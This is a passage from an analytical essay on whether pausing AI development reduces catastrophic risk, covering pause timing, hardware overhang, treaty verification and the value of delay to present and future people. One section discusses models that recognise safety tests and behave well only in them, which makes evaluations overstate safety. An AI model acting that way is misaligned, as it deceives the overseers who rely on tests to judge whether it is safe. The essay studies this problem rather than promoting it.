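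Waiting may also be much more dangerous in the late period. In the comparison above, a late pause of 1.3 years loses its whole advantage over an early one if the background hazard during the late pause is about 7.5% a year. That rate is far above most estimates for the present world, but well below the hazard of 0.6 a month that Gan assigns to the end of development. Bostrom and Gan reach opposite conclusions about late pauses mainly because Bostrom assumes the new system is not yet in general use, while Gan assumes that models keep running during the pause. A late pause is therefore much safer if developers can study the system without letting it act in the outside world.

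There is also a political reason to save a pause until late. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. But waiting is politically risky too, because governments that have never verified a halt would have to learn how in the few months when it mattered most.

### Measuring progress

Launch risk can't be observed, so nobody has a direct record of how fast it has been falling. The views of senior researchers are one substitute. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company and accused leading developers of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic still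 had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

The statement comes from Hubinger, whose job is to solve the problem, though many people dismissed it as a blunder or as marketing before the company's stock market listing. It shows that much safety work remained in late 2026. It is weaker evidence about the value of a delay, because Hubinger described how much risk remained, not how fast it was falling. A supporter of delay can say that researchers plainly need more time. Barnett could answer that years of work have not produced a plan, so a few more may not either.

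Tests of AI models are another substitute, but better results do not always mean safer models. Suppose models misbehave in 20% of tests one year and 10% the next. Launch risk may have halved, or the models may have learned to recognise half of the tests in which they would otherwise have misbehaved, and to behave well in those. In the second case, their conduct in real use would be as bad as before, and a government that relied on the test results would wrongly believe that its delay was working.

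If a system can recognise tests, passing them is also weaker evidence that it is safe. In the earlier example, where launch risk was either 2% or 38%, five passes lowered the average risk from 20% to 5.3%. If the more dangerous system recognises half of the tests and always passes those, the average after five passes is 12%. If it recognises all of them, the average is about 21%, slightly higher than before testing, because only the safer system could have failed a test.

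Tests have a limited effect in Bostrom's simulation even when systems don't game them. They are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% launch risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, with AGI five years away and safety improving by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a similar scenario where AGI is available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because decision-makers stop waiting when a system keeps passing. If those systems were passing because they recognised the tests, the risk would be higher still.

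## What happens to the danger when the restraint ends

Besides affecting safety research, a delay changes how fast AI develops afterwards, and so how many years the world spends in danger. Some people expect the later period to be safer as a result, while others expect it to be much more dangerous.

### A shorter dangerous period

On the hopeful view, a well-prepared world could get through the dangerous range of AI capability in fewer years. Governments could train inspectors and negotiate treaties before the danger begins rather than during it. Semafor describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 as a temporary pause in which the industry can "build some scaffolding around safe development".

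Hardware could also shorten the period. In Gan's 18-month model of AI development, computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do. After a year's pause they have four times as much, which makes research about twice as fast, so state hazard accumulates over fewer months. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers total risk from 75% to 70.3%, because it adds 0.028 to H during the wait but removes 0.201 afterwards.

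This is an odd argument for a pause, because it relies on the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give for speeding technology up, which is that the world then spends less time at each dangerous level. It works only if the pause comes early, while the models in use are fairly safe. In the same calculation, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises total risk.

### Overhang

Critics of a pause expect the same burst of speed and fear it. They call the hardware and algorithms that accumulate during a halt an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. Hardware improves throughout the ban, so developers can train much larger systems as soon as it ends. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, perhaps in a single jump, until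 they return to their old trend.

In that case the ban would have delayed the most capable systems very little, and people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes along the way. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book described two other dangers. More hardware makes it harder to limit how much an AI can reach. It also gives small projects a better chance of success, and Bostrom expected them to be less concerned about safety.

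Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) applies the argument to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 while still adding computing power. Forethought expects computing power to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks, and in 2040 it might take a day.

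These figures depend heavily on how much faster research becomes with more hardware. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a 100-fold increase in computing power would make research 10 times faster, which is still a drastic change but smaller than the 25 times in Forethought's calculation.

### From ten years to six

Both sides can be right. Suppose the world would normally take ten years to cross the dangerous range, at a hazard of 2% a year, so H is 0.2. A five-year pause before the range begins carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and lets the world cross the range in six years. Whether the pause reduces total risk depends on how the yearly hazard responds to speed, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent with the exponent ζ in their model of step risk.

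| Case | Yearly hazard while crossing | H while crossing | Total risk, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2.0% | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Pause, hazard does not depend on speed | 2.0% | 0.12 | 12.2% |
| Pause, hazard proportional to speed | 3.3% | 0.20 | 18.9% |
| Pause, hazard grows with the square of speed | 5.6% | 0.33 | 29.1% |

The hazard might grow with the square of the speed of development if developers need a fixed time to find the faults in each new system. At twice the speed, twice as many systems appear each year, and each is twice as likely to have a successor before anyone has found its faults.

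In reality the hazard is probably a mixture. Suppose a share s of it grows with the square of speed and the rest does not depend on speed. Leaving aside the small hazard of the pause itself, crossing the range v times as fast raises H if

s > 1/(1 + v)

Crossing in six years instead of ten makes v about 1.67 times the normal speed, so the faster crossing is more dangerous if s is above 37.5%. At 25 times the normal speed, that threshold falls to 4%. A small overhang could therefore make the world safer, but a very large one would almost certainly make it more dangerous.

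Preparation can also shorten the dangerous period without speeding up AI progress. If new defences make the last four years' worth of the range harmless, crossing the rest at the old pace takes six years, and H is 0.12 however strongly the hazard responds to speed. Inspectors and vaccines are therefore a much safer way to shorten the period than a stockpile of chips.

### How large an overhang to expect

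In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts looked at the history of other technologies and found no overhangs. The discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong mentions two possible exceptions. Land speed records showed some catch-up growth that did not last, and something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars, though not to the navies of other great powers.

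This record is some evidence against a sudden jump, but AI could differ from those technologies because chipmakers might still have plenty of customers during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, also on LessWrong, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, factories, research and infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. All of these are bottlenecks, so a pause that slowed them together would leave no large surplus to release. A commenter replied by imagining a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips came out, each about four times better than the last. A billion dollars would then buy roughly 64 times as much computing power as before.

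Which of them is right depends largely on whether AI stays profitable. A ban that shut down the industry would probably reduce investment. But the simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, and companies with paying customers would keep buying chips. Plan A deliberately adds computing power, so the argument about falling investment hardly applies to it.

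### What the restraint covers

If only training is halted, companies can still accumulate a lot of data and technical knowledge. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that, under its simplest option, companies might generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

Limits on hardware would leave a smaller overhang and might also slow progress in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. If this is correct, a complete freeze on hardware would leave almost no overhang. The paper calls the assumption contestable, since it rules out AI that rapidly improves its own software on existing chips.

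A ban on research would address algorithms directly, but inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips. A long ban on deployment alone could be the most dangerous for the public, because companies would keep building stronger models in private, and people would then encounter them all at once without time to adapt to weaker ones first. A short ban while researchers study a finished system could be safer, since Bostrom expects a late pause to bring safety gains.

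The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. In the ten-year example, suppose the five-year pause comes halfway through the range and the hazard comes entirely from systems already in use. The first half adds 0.1 to H, the pause adds another 0.1, and the second half, which takes three years instead of five, adds 0.06. H is then 0.26, compared with 0.2 without a pause and 0.13 if the same pause had come before the dangerous systems existed.

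### Ending a restraint gradually

An overhang makes a sudden advance possible, but developers don't have to use it all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a cap on the computing power used for training could end abruptly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a shock like the launch of Sputnik. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but "far from inevitable".

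A regulator could instead limit the pace after the pause and have developers use the extra hardware for safety. Gan calculates that after a year's pause, a developer could match its original rate of progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In the most cautious version of this policy, developers spend a year on safety research alone, then devote all the spare computing power to safety too. Total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes. But customers would receive no AI services for two and a half years, so companies would press hard for an earlier end.

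That policy works only while the rules hold. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's emergency measure for a breakdown of the deal. The parties would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, for example because each rival holds a kill switch for the other's chips. This would remove much of the hardware overhang, though better algorithms would remain. The measure would also have to work during a crisis, when either government might have found a way to disable the switches.

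### Less careful developers and secret projects

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but offers little evidence about how likely each is. Several would make the world more dangerous after the pause than it would have been without one.

AI development may continue elsewhere, among less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that restrains itself while a rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, two of the rules tested, a cap on monthly risk and a requirement to use only older models for AI research, lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk to the world. They slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up, and Gan assumes the rival learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

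The best reply is that a pause by the leader slows the rival too. Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, so although China is only four to eight months behind, the AI Futures Project estimates that it would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In Gan's model, the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, but Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so it isn't independent support.

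A pause can be worthwhile even if it gives a careless rival some chance of launching first. Suppose the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's launch from 20% to 15%, while a launch by the rival would carry a 40% risk. The pause then lowers total risk as long as the rival's chance of launching first is below one in five.

An international agreement would bind the rival, but Bostrom warns that some parties may cheat. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. Supporters of an agreement answer that inspectors could catch a secret AI project in time, but this becomes harder as hardware improves. In Gan's example, a country that secretly resumed development at the start of a pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, while one that resumed two years into the pause would need less than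 six. Catching it in time would require more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a long agreement needs limits on hardware as well as on training.

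Bostrom also fears that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military. The work could then focus more on destructive uses, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. This is conjecture, though reasonable. A supporter of a pause can reply that armed forces will want powerful AI in any case, and that the law doesn't have to exempt them. Bostrom says that an international ban with effective verification might avoid the problem.

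### Whether people would agree to pause again

Bostrom's concern that a premature pause would make people refuse a later one is also conjecture. The AI Futures Project instead expects an early pause to set a precedent and teach governments how to run the next one. A pause that caused little disruption might well do this, while an expensive one with no visible benefit might turn voters against the idea.

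He also worries that if a campaign for a pause fails and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to warnings. There is now some evidence against this. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The leading developers did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress. The failed campaign evidently did not discredit the cause for long, although rapid progress in AI may have outweighed any loss of trust.

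### Enforcement powers

A state or international body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might become dangerous itself. Bostrom thinks such powers could move the world towards totalitarianism. Even a 1% chance that a pause leads to a permanent dictatorship would add as much to total risk as ten years of waiting at a risk of 0.1% a year.

In *AI Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that many defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. He adds that efforts to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands make any shocks more sudden when they come.

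A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that opponents of nuclear arms control also warned that it would lead to dictatorship. Governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons, and no world dictatorship has followed. This is evidence that governments can restrain a dangerous technology without total surveillance, but it is more convincing for a short pause than a long one. Nuclear weapons still require rare materials and large facilities. Training the most powerful AI also requires large facilities today, but better chips and algorithms will let smaller ones do the same work. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control it any more. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch far more people than they do now.

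### A pause that never ends

The last item on Bostrom's list is a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban, or that governments keep extending without ever deciding to make it permanent. He suggests that people may put off a frightening launch each time its date arrives, or that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries more about delay under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

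Critics of a pause have also argued in forum debates that moratoriums tend to be extended. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months, but the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Bans on human cloning also show no sign of ending. The critics point out that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe, so a pause that required proof might continue by default. Fear of the overhang could also make governments reluctant to end the pause.

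Other moratoriums have ended quickly. Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA soon after a voluntary halt in 1974, once they had agreed on safety rules, and the US government's 2014 pause on funding some risky virus research lasted three years. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever tested. These cases are too few to establish a general tendency, but they suggest that a moratorium is more likely to end when powerful groups want the technology, as many governments and companies want advanced AI.

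*A short summary of AI 2040* predicts that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race might resume in worse conditions. A pause cannot both collapse and last forever, so the more likely a critic thinks one outcome is, the less they can worry about the other. A fixed expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely but a sudden release more likely. The stepwise restraint that Carlsmith favours could reduce both dangers if developers can meet its standards.

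Total risk under a permanent ban also grows more slowly than one might expect. If the hazard under a ban is 0.1% a year, the ban would have to last 223 years to be as dangerous as launching superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe. At 1% a year, it would take only 22 years.

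## What a postponed catastrophe is worth

Even if the sceptic is right that a ten-year halt leaves total risk unchanged, the case against the halt still depends on its last premise, that only the chance of the catastrophe ever happening matters. Many people would hesitate to accept that premise. If a catastrophe that would have killed 8 billion people next year happens eleven years from now instead, people live roughly 80 billion more years in total, about as much as a billion lives of 80 years each.

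If the launch would have gone well, the halt also delays its benefits by ten years. Whether the gain outweighs this loss depends on how humanity's future ends.

### Fixed and progress-driven ends

Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, asks what would happen if every kind of progress happened a year sooner. Life has tended to get better, so reaching each later stage sooner seems to be a lasting benefit, but that depends on what determines when humanity ends. The date may be fixed, as it would be if humanity lasted until the sun burned out. Or progress may bring about the end, for example through a technology that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it.

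The same reasoning applies in reverse to a delay. Suppose humanity has five decades left and life keeps improving, so that the decades are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. A ten-year standstill inserts another decade at today's level.

| Case | Value of each decade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No standstill | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Standstill, progress-driven end | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |
| Standstill, fixed end | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |

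If progress determines when the end comes, humanity still lives through all five original decades and gains the extra one. But if the end comes on a fixed date, the extra decade pushes the best one past that date, so humanity loses a decade worth 5 and gains one worth 1.

The general result appears in Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end. A short delay of d years then changes the value of the future by

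- v₀ × d, if progress brings about the end
- −(v₁ − v₀) × d, if the end date is fixed

Neither expression includes the length of the future, so a year's delay is worth about the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value. The gain in the progress-driven case also assumes that life today is good on balance, because an extra year of misery would make things worse.

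A catastrophe caused by AI resembles the progress-driven case, because it would happen when developers deployed a certain kind of system, not on a fixed date. If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, halting all progress for a year would add a year of human life and sacrifice nothing. Halting only AI would be slightly better, because medicine and other fields would keep improving. But a halt in only one country would gain no time if a rival would launch first anyway, because the rival's launch date is effectively fixed.

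Most people think a launch might also succeed. Suppose it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, whenever it happens, and that humanity otherwise survives until a fixed date. A one-year delay then has an expected value of

0.2 × v₀ − 0.8 × (v₁ − v₀) = v₀ − 0.8 × v₁

The delay is worthwhile only if the final years are less than 1.25 times as good as the present. If they are ten times as good, the delay loses the equivalent of seven present years. With a 95% chance of catastrophe, the delay would do harm only if the final years were more than 20 times as good. Ord similarly calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as today's, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to make faster progress good on average.

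But a successful launch might not lead to a fixed end. Humanity could still run out of resources too early, decay under its own bureaucracy or destroy itself with some later invention. The delay would push these ends back too, so it would again add a year. Ord does not try to settle which kind of end is more likely, and nobody else is in a good position to. So even when total risk is fixed, it is uncertain whether delay adds or subtracts value, but the difference is only a few years' worth unless the final years are vastly better than the present.

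### Thorstad's Simple Model

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model that Ord had proposed, in which catastrophe is certain eventually and only its date can change. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the future is worth

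v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. If humanity survives the century, it gets the century itself and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The cut raises the chance of surviving by f × r, so it is worth

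f × r × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a proportionally shorter future to save. Removing the risk completely is worth one century, and removing all risk for ten years is worth ten years.

A permanent reduction is worth much more. If people cut the risk by a fraction f in every century, the gain is f/(1 − f) × v/r. The table gives the gains in centuries of value.

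| Reduction | Gain if r is 20% | Gain if r is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of this century's risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All of this century's risk | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the risk in every century | 5 | 50 |
| Nine-tenths of the risk in every century | 45 | 450 |

Temporary reductions in risk are still enormously valuable by ordinary standards. Few policies could give everyone ten more years of life. Thorstad disputes the much stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than goals such as reducing poverty. In the Simple Model, lowering this century's risk by one part in a trillion may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

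The limit of one century depends on the Simple Model's assumptions. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, eliminating this century's 20% risk is worth five centuries at today's level. The time of perils hypothesis can raise the value much further. Thorstad's earlier working paper gives an example in which risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the Simple Model.

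*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum reply, raises the same objection as Shulman to assuming that risk will never fall. Suppose someone sees a 99% chance that risk will stay at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it will drop to 0.1% after this century. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth about three centuries, compared with one if risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the possible drop is to 0.01%, removing this century's risk is worth about 21 centuries.

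These higher values apply only when people remove risk rather than postpone it. A pure delay is worth the time it adds, at the quality of life people have during it. If a halt inserts a safe century before the same two dangerous centuries, it is worth one century, just as in the Simple Model. The same is true when life improves over time, if the improvement also stops during the halt.

Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2% in every century leaves the total risk at 100%, but it extends the expected future from four centuries to 49. From an impersonal view, this would be a huge improvement. The chance that catastrophe ever happens is therefore a good guide to value only when avoiding it would lead to a future far longer than any delay.

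### Ten million years for one percentage point

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom assumed a future of that kind and estimated that people could eventually live around some ten trillion stars in the local supercluster of galaxies. Every second of delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses it. On these figures, a ten-year halt would forgo more than 10²¹ lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for haste.

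Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would forfeit only a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction would forfeit all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion, because distant galaxies move out of reach. At that rate, one percentage point would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

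On this view, a ten-year halt that left total risk unchanged would therefore be a very small loss, about two parts in a billion of humanity's potential. A cut in total risk of two in a billion would more than make up for it. By the same arithmetic, a halt that raises total risk even slightly is a bad choice. In the earlier example, where a ten-year pause raised total risk from 33.0% to 34.3%, the harm would equal that of a delay of more than 13 million years. On an impersonal view, then, the probability of catastrophe matters far more than its date.

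The date would matter more if the value of human life kept growing exponentially until the end. At 2% growth a year, most of the value would lie in the final decades, and one year of delay would lose about 2% of the future's total value, which is as bad as a large increase in risk. But *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, an online discussion of the book in which Ord's framework appears, calls such growth unlikely over the very long run. After ten thousand years at 2%, a year of human life would have to be worth about 10⁸⁶ times as much as today, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

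The date also matters if welfare is discounted simply because it comes later, as some economists do. At 1% a year, everything that follows a ten-year halt would count for about a tenth less, whether it was a catastrophe or a cure for ageing. Ord rejects this practice and cites experiments suggesting that people are roughly indifferent to timing when they choose on behalf of their children or future generations.

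Matthew Barnett, who doubts that a pause would make AI much safer, raises a different objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026): Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid but not AI. An asteroid would leave nobody to settle the stars. AI systems that destroyed humanity would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but they could build a civilisation of their own.

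This matters only if the AI civilisation would be nearly as valuable as a human one. If it were half as valuable, reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of more than five million years. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI systems would have moral value too, but that does not show that their lives would go as well as human lives. A stronger point is that nobody can predict which civilisation would do better over billions of years. Someone who finds the two equally promising has no impersonal reason to prefer human survival, and would have to judge a delay by its effects on people now alive.

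Like the sceptic, Barnett demands that a delay bring a lasting improvement. A real reduction in launch risk would bring one, at least when the risk is extinction, because an extinct species cannot recover. Few other policies have such reliably lasting effects.

### Who receives the extra years

A delay affects three groups differently: people now alive, people born during the delay, and people who would live only if the catastrophe never came.

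According to Our World in Data, 132 million people were born in 2025 and 63 million died. Suppose a catastrophe would come today without a halt and in ten years with one. At the 2025 rates, people now alive would live about 79 billion more years in total, allowing for the some 630 million who would die of ordinary causes during the halt. Another 1.3 billion people would be born during the halt and would live about 7 billion years in total. More than nine-tenths of the extra years would therefore go to people who already exist, so the value of the postponement to people living through it would be nearly the same on a person-affecting view as on an impersonal one.

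Person-affecting and impersonal views would disagree about the children. Without the halt these children would never exist, so a person-affecting view counts their few years neither as a benefit to them nor as a reason for the halt. It also gives no weight to their lives ending in catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Handfield explains in *A good exit* that postponing extinction always benefits the generation that would otherwise be the last. The people who become the last generation instead have no corresponding complaint, because they would otherwise never have existed. An impersonal view does count the children, but it counts them as a gain only if such short lives are worth starting.

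The membership of these groups changes over time. By the end of a ten-year halt, about one person in seven would have been born since it began. A government that counts only existing people would ignore them when agreeing to the halt, but would have to count them when deciding whether to extend it.

Handfield quotes an earlier argument by James Lenman that some generation must be the last, and its projects will be cut short whenever that happens, so from an impersonal standpoint the date makes no obvious difference. The argument is convincing about the misfortune itself, but it leaves out the good years that people would live in the meantime. *Unfinished Business* develops another reason to care about the date, first suggested by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If humanity died out soon, it would leave important work undone. Ten more years might be enough to finish some of that work, though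 probably not the most ambitious parts.

People who would live only if the catastrophe never came could vastly outnumber everyone else. Barnett cites Bostrom's estimate of more than 10²³ future lives. A pure delay does not raise the chance that such people will exist, but it does change who they would be. Handfield notes that almost any policy alters who is conceived, and that after a century or so nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. A person-affecting view gives these possible people no weight, so on that view the figures in "Astronomical Waste" have no bearing on whether to delay.

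Some philosophers object to giving future people weight simply by adding up their happiness. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction*, reports the common complaint that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. Adding up happiness also makes it hard to explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not, since a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness. If the quality of the future matters in this way, a halt that left the chance of survival unchanged could still be worth far more than ten years, provided people used the time to make a dystopia less likely.

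## When waiting costs people now alive more than it saves them

Postponing a catastrophe that is bound to happen gives people extra years. But a launch of superintelligence might succeed and bring far better medicine. In that case, everyone who dies during the delay loses the chance of a much longer life. A delay can therefore do people now alive more harm than good, even if it lowers total risk.

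In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most years of life. He compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and thinks it is a mistake to compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will be fatal fairly soon. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone else now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

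### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. People would still die, for example in accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone at once.

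If the launch risk is q, launching now gives the average person (1 − q) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 years as long as q is below about 97%. The threshold is lower if success would add fewer years, and higher if it would also make life better.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Break-even launch risk | Break-even if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
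| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The top row describes a world where superintelligence cures some diseases but does little about ageing.

These figures assume that everyone would get the new medicine. One commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper doubted this. If only one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest still lived for 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the break-even risk would fall to 25%.

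Another commenter objected that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the extreme case where every failure means 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good, the break-even risk would be 49%.

### A delay with no safety progress

Suppose the launch risk stays the same however long the world waits. Let S be the chance that a person lives until the launch, which is about 78% for a ten-year delay. The person's expected years of life are then

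(1 − S) × 40 + S × (1 − q) × 1,400

This is a weighted average of the 40 years that people would get if nobody ever launched superintelligence and the (1 − q) × 1,400 years they would get from an immediate launch. A longer delay gives more weight to the 40 years. So delay alone adds expected years only if never launching would add even more, which requires a launch risk above 97%, or above 33% if success would extend life expectancy only to 60 years.

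| Life expectancy after success | Launch risk | Launch now | Launch in ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 20% | 1,120 | 881 | 40 |
| 1,400 years | 50% | 700 | 554 | 40 |
| 1,400 years | 98% | 28 | 31 | 40 |
| 60 years | 20% | 48 | 46 | 40 |
| 60 years | 50% | 30 | 32 | 40 |

If launching AI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe but would otherwise give people another 1,400 years of life, delaying the launch by one year shortens the average person's expected life by about 16 years. This is because one person in forty dies during that year and loses a 50% chance of living those extra years.

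A supporter of a halt might tell the sceptic that a delay gives people extra years of life even if it leaves total risk unchanged. That is clearly true if the launch is almost certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. At more moderate levels of risk, it is true only if people would gain fairly little from a successful launch.

### How long to wait when safety improves

In Bostrom's timing model, waiting also makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, so that m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If q is the launch risk today and k is the rate of safety progress, the delay that gives people the most expected years is

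t = (1/k) × ln[ q(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, which makes k about 10.5% because the formula treats progress as continuous. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years to the average person's expected life. Deaths during that year reduce it by only about 17 years. As the risk falls, the gain from each further year of waiting shrinks and the loss grows. The best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the launch risk is about 19%.

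Under Damon Binder's rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the world would wait until the risk was about 1%. His condition is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of catastrophe instead of a person's yearly risk of dying, so it supports a much longer wait.

The next table applies both rules to this case. Total risk includes a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

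| Delay | Launch risk | Chance of living until the launch | Expected years of life | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 | 50% |
| 9.4 years (Bostrom) | 19% | 79% | 910 | 19% |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 | 8% |
| 38 years (Binder) | 1% | 39% | 565 | 5% |

For the first 9.4 years, waiting benefits people now alive and lowers total risk. After that, waiting longer still lowers total risk but makes them worse off. Waiting 38 years would leave them worse off than launching immediately with a 50% chance of extinction, even though total risk would be a tenth as high.

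The best delay also depends on the speed of safety progress. The figures below are in years.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.9 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who reprogrammed the model noticed the mistake, and the formula does give 31.4. The figure 14.3 is correct for a risk of 80%, so it was probably a copying error. The mistake has little effect on the argument, because it concerns only a very high risk that falls very slowly.

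The same commenter worried that the launch would never come. If the best delay is three years, a government that repeats the calculation a year later might find that it should wait another three. That would happen only if safety had not improved during that year. Otherwise, the launch risk would be closer to the threshold, and the remaining delay would be two years.

### How fast people are really dying

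Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but his model spreads the deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, would die in the first year. Only about 0.8% of the world's population died in 2025. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die several decades from now, so far fewer would die during a wait of ten or twenty years than the model implies.

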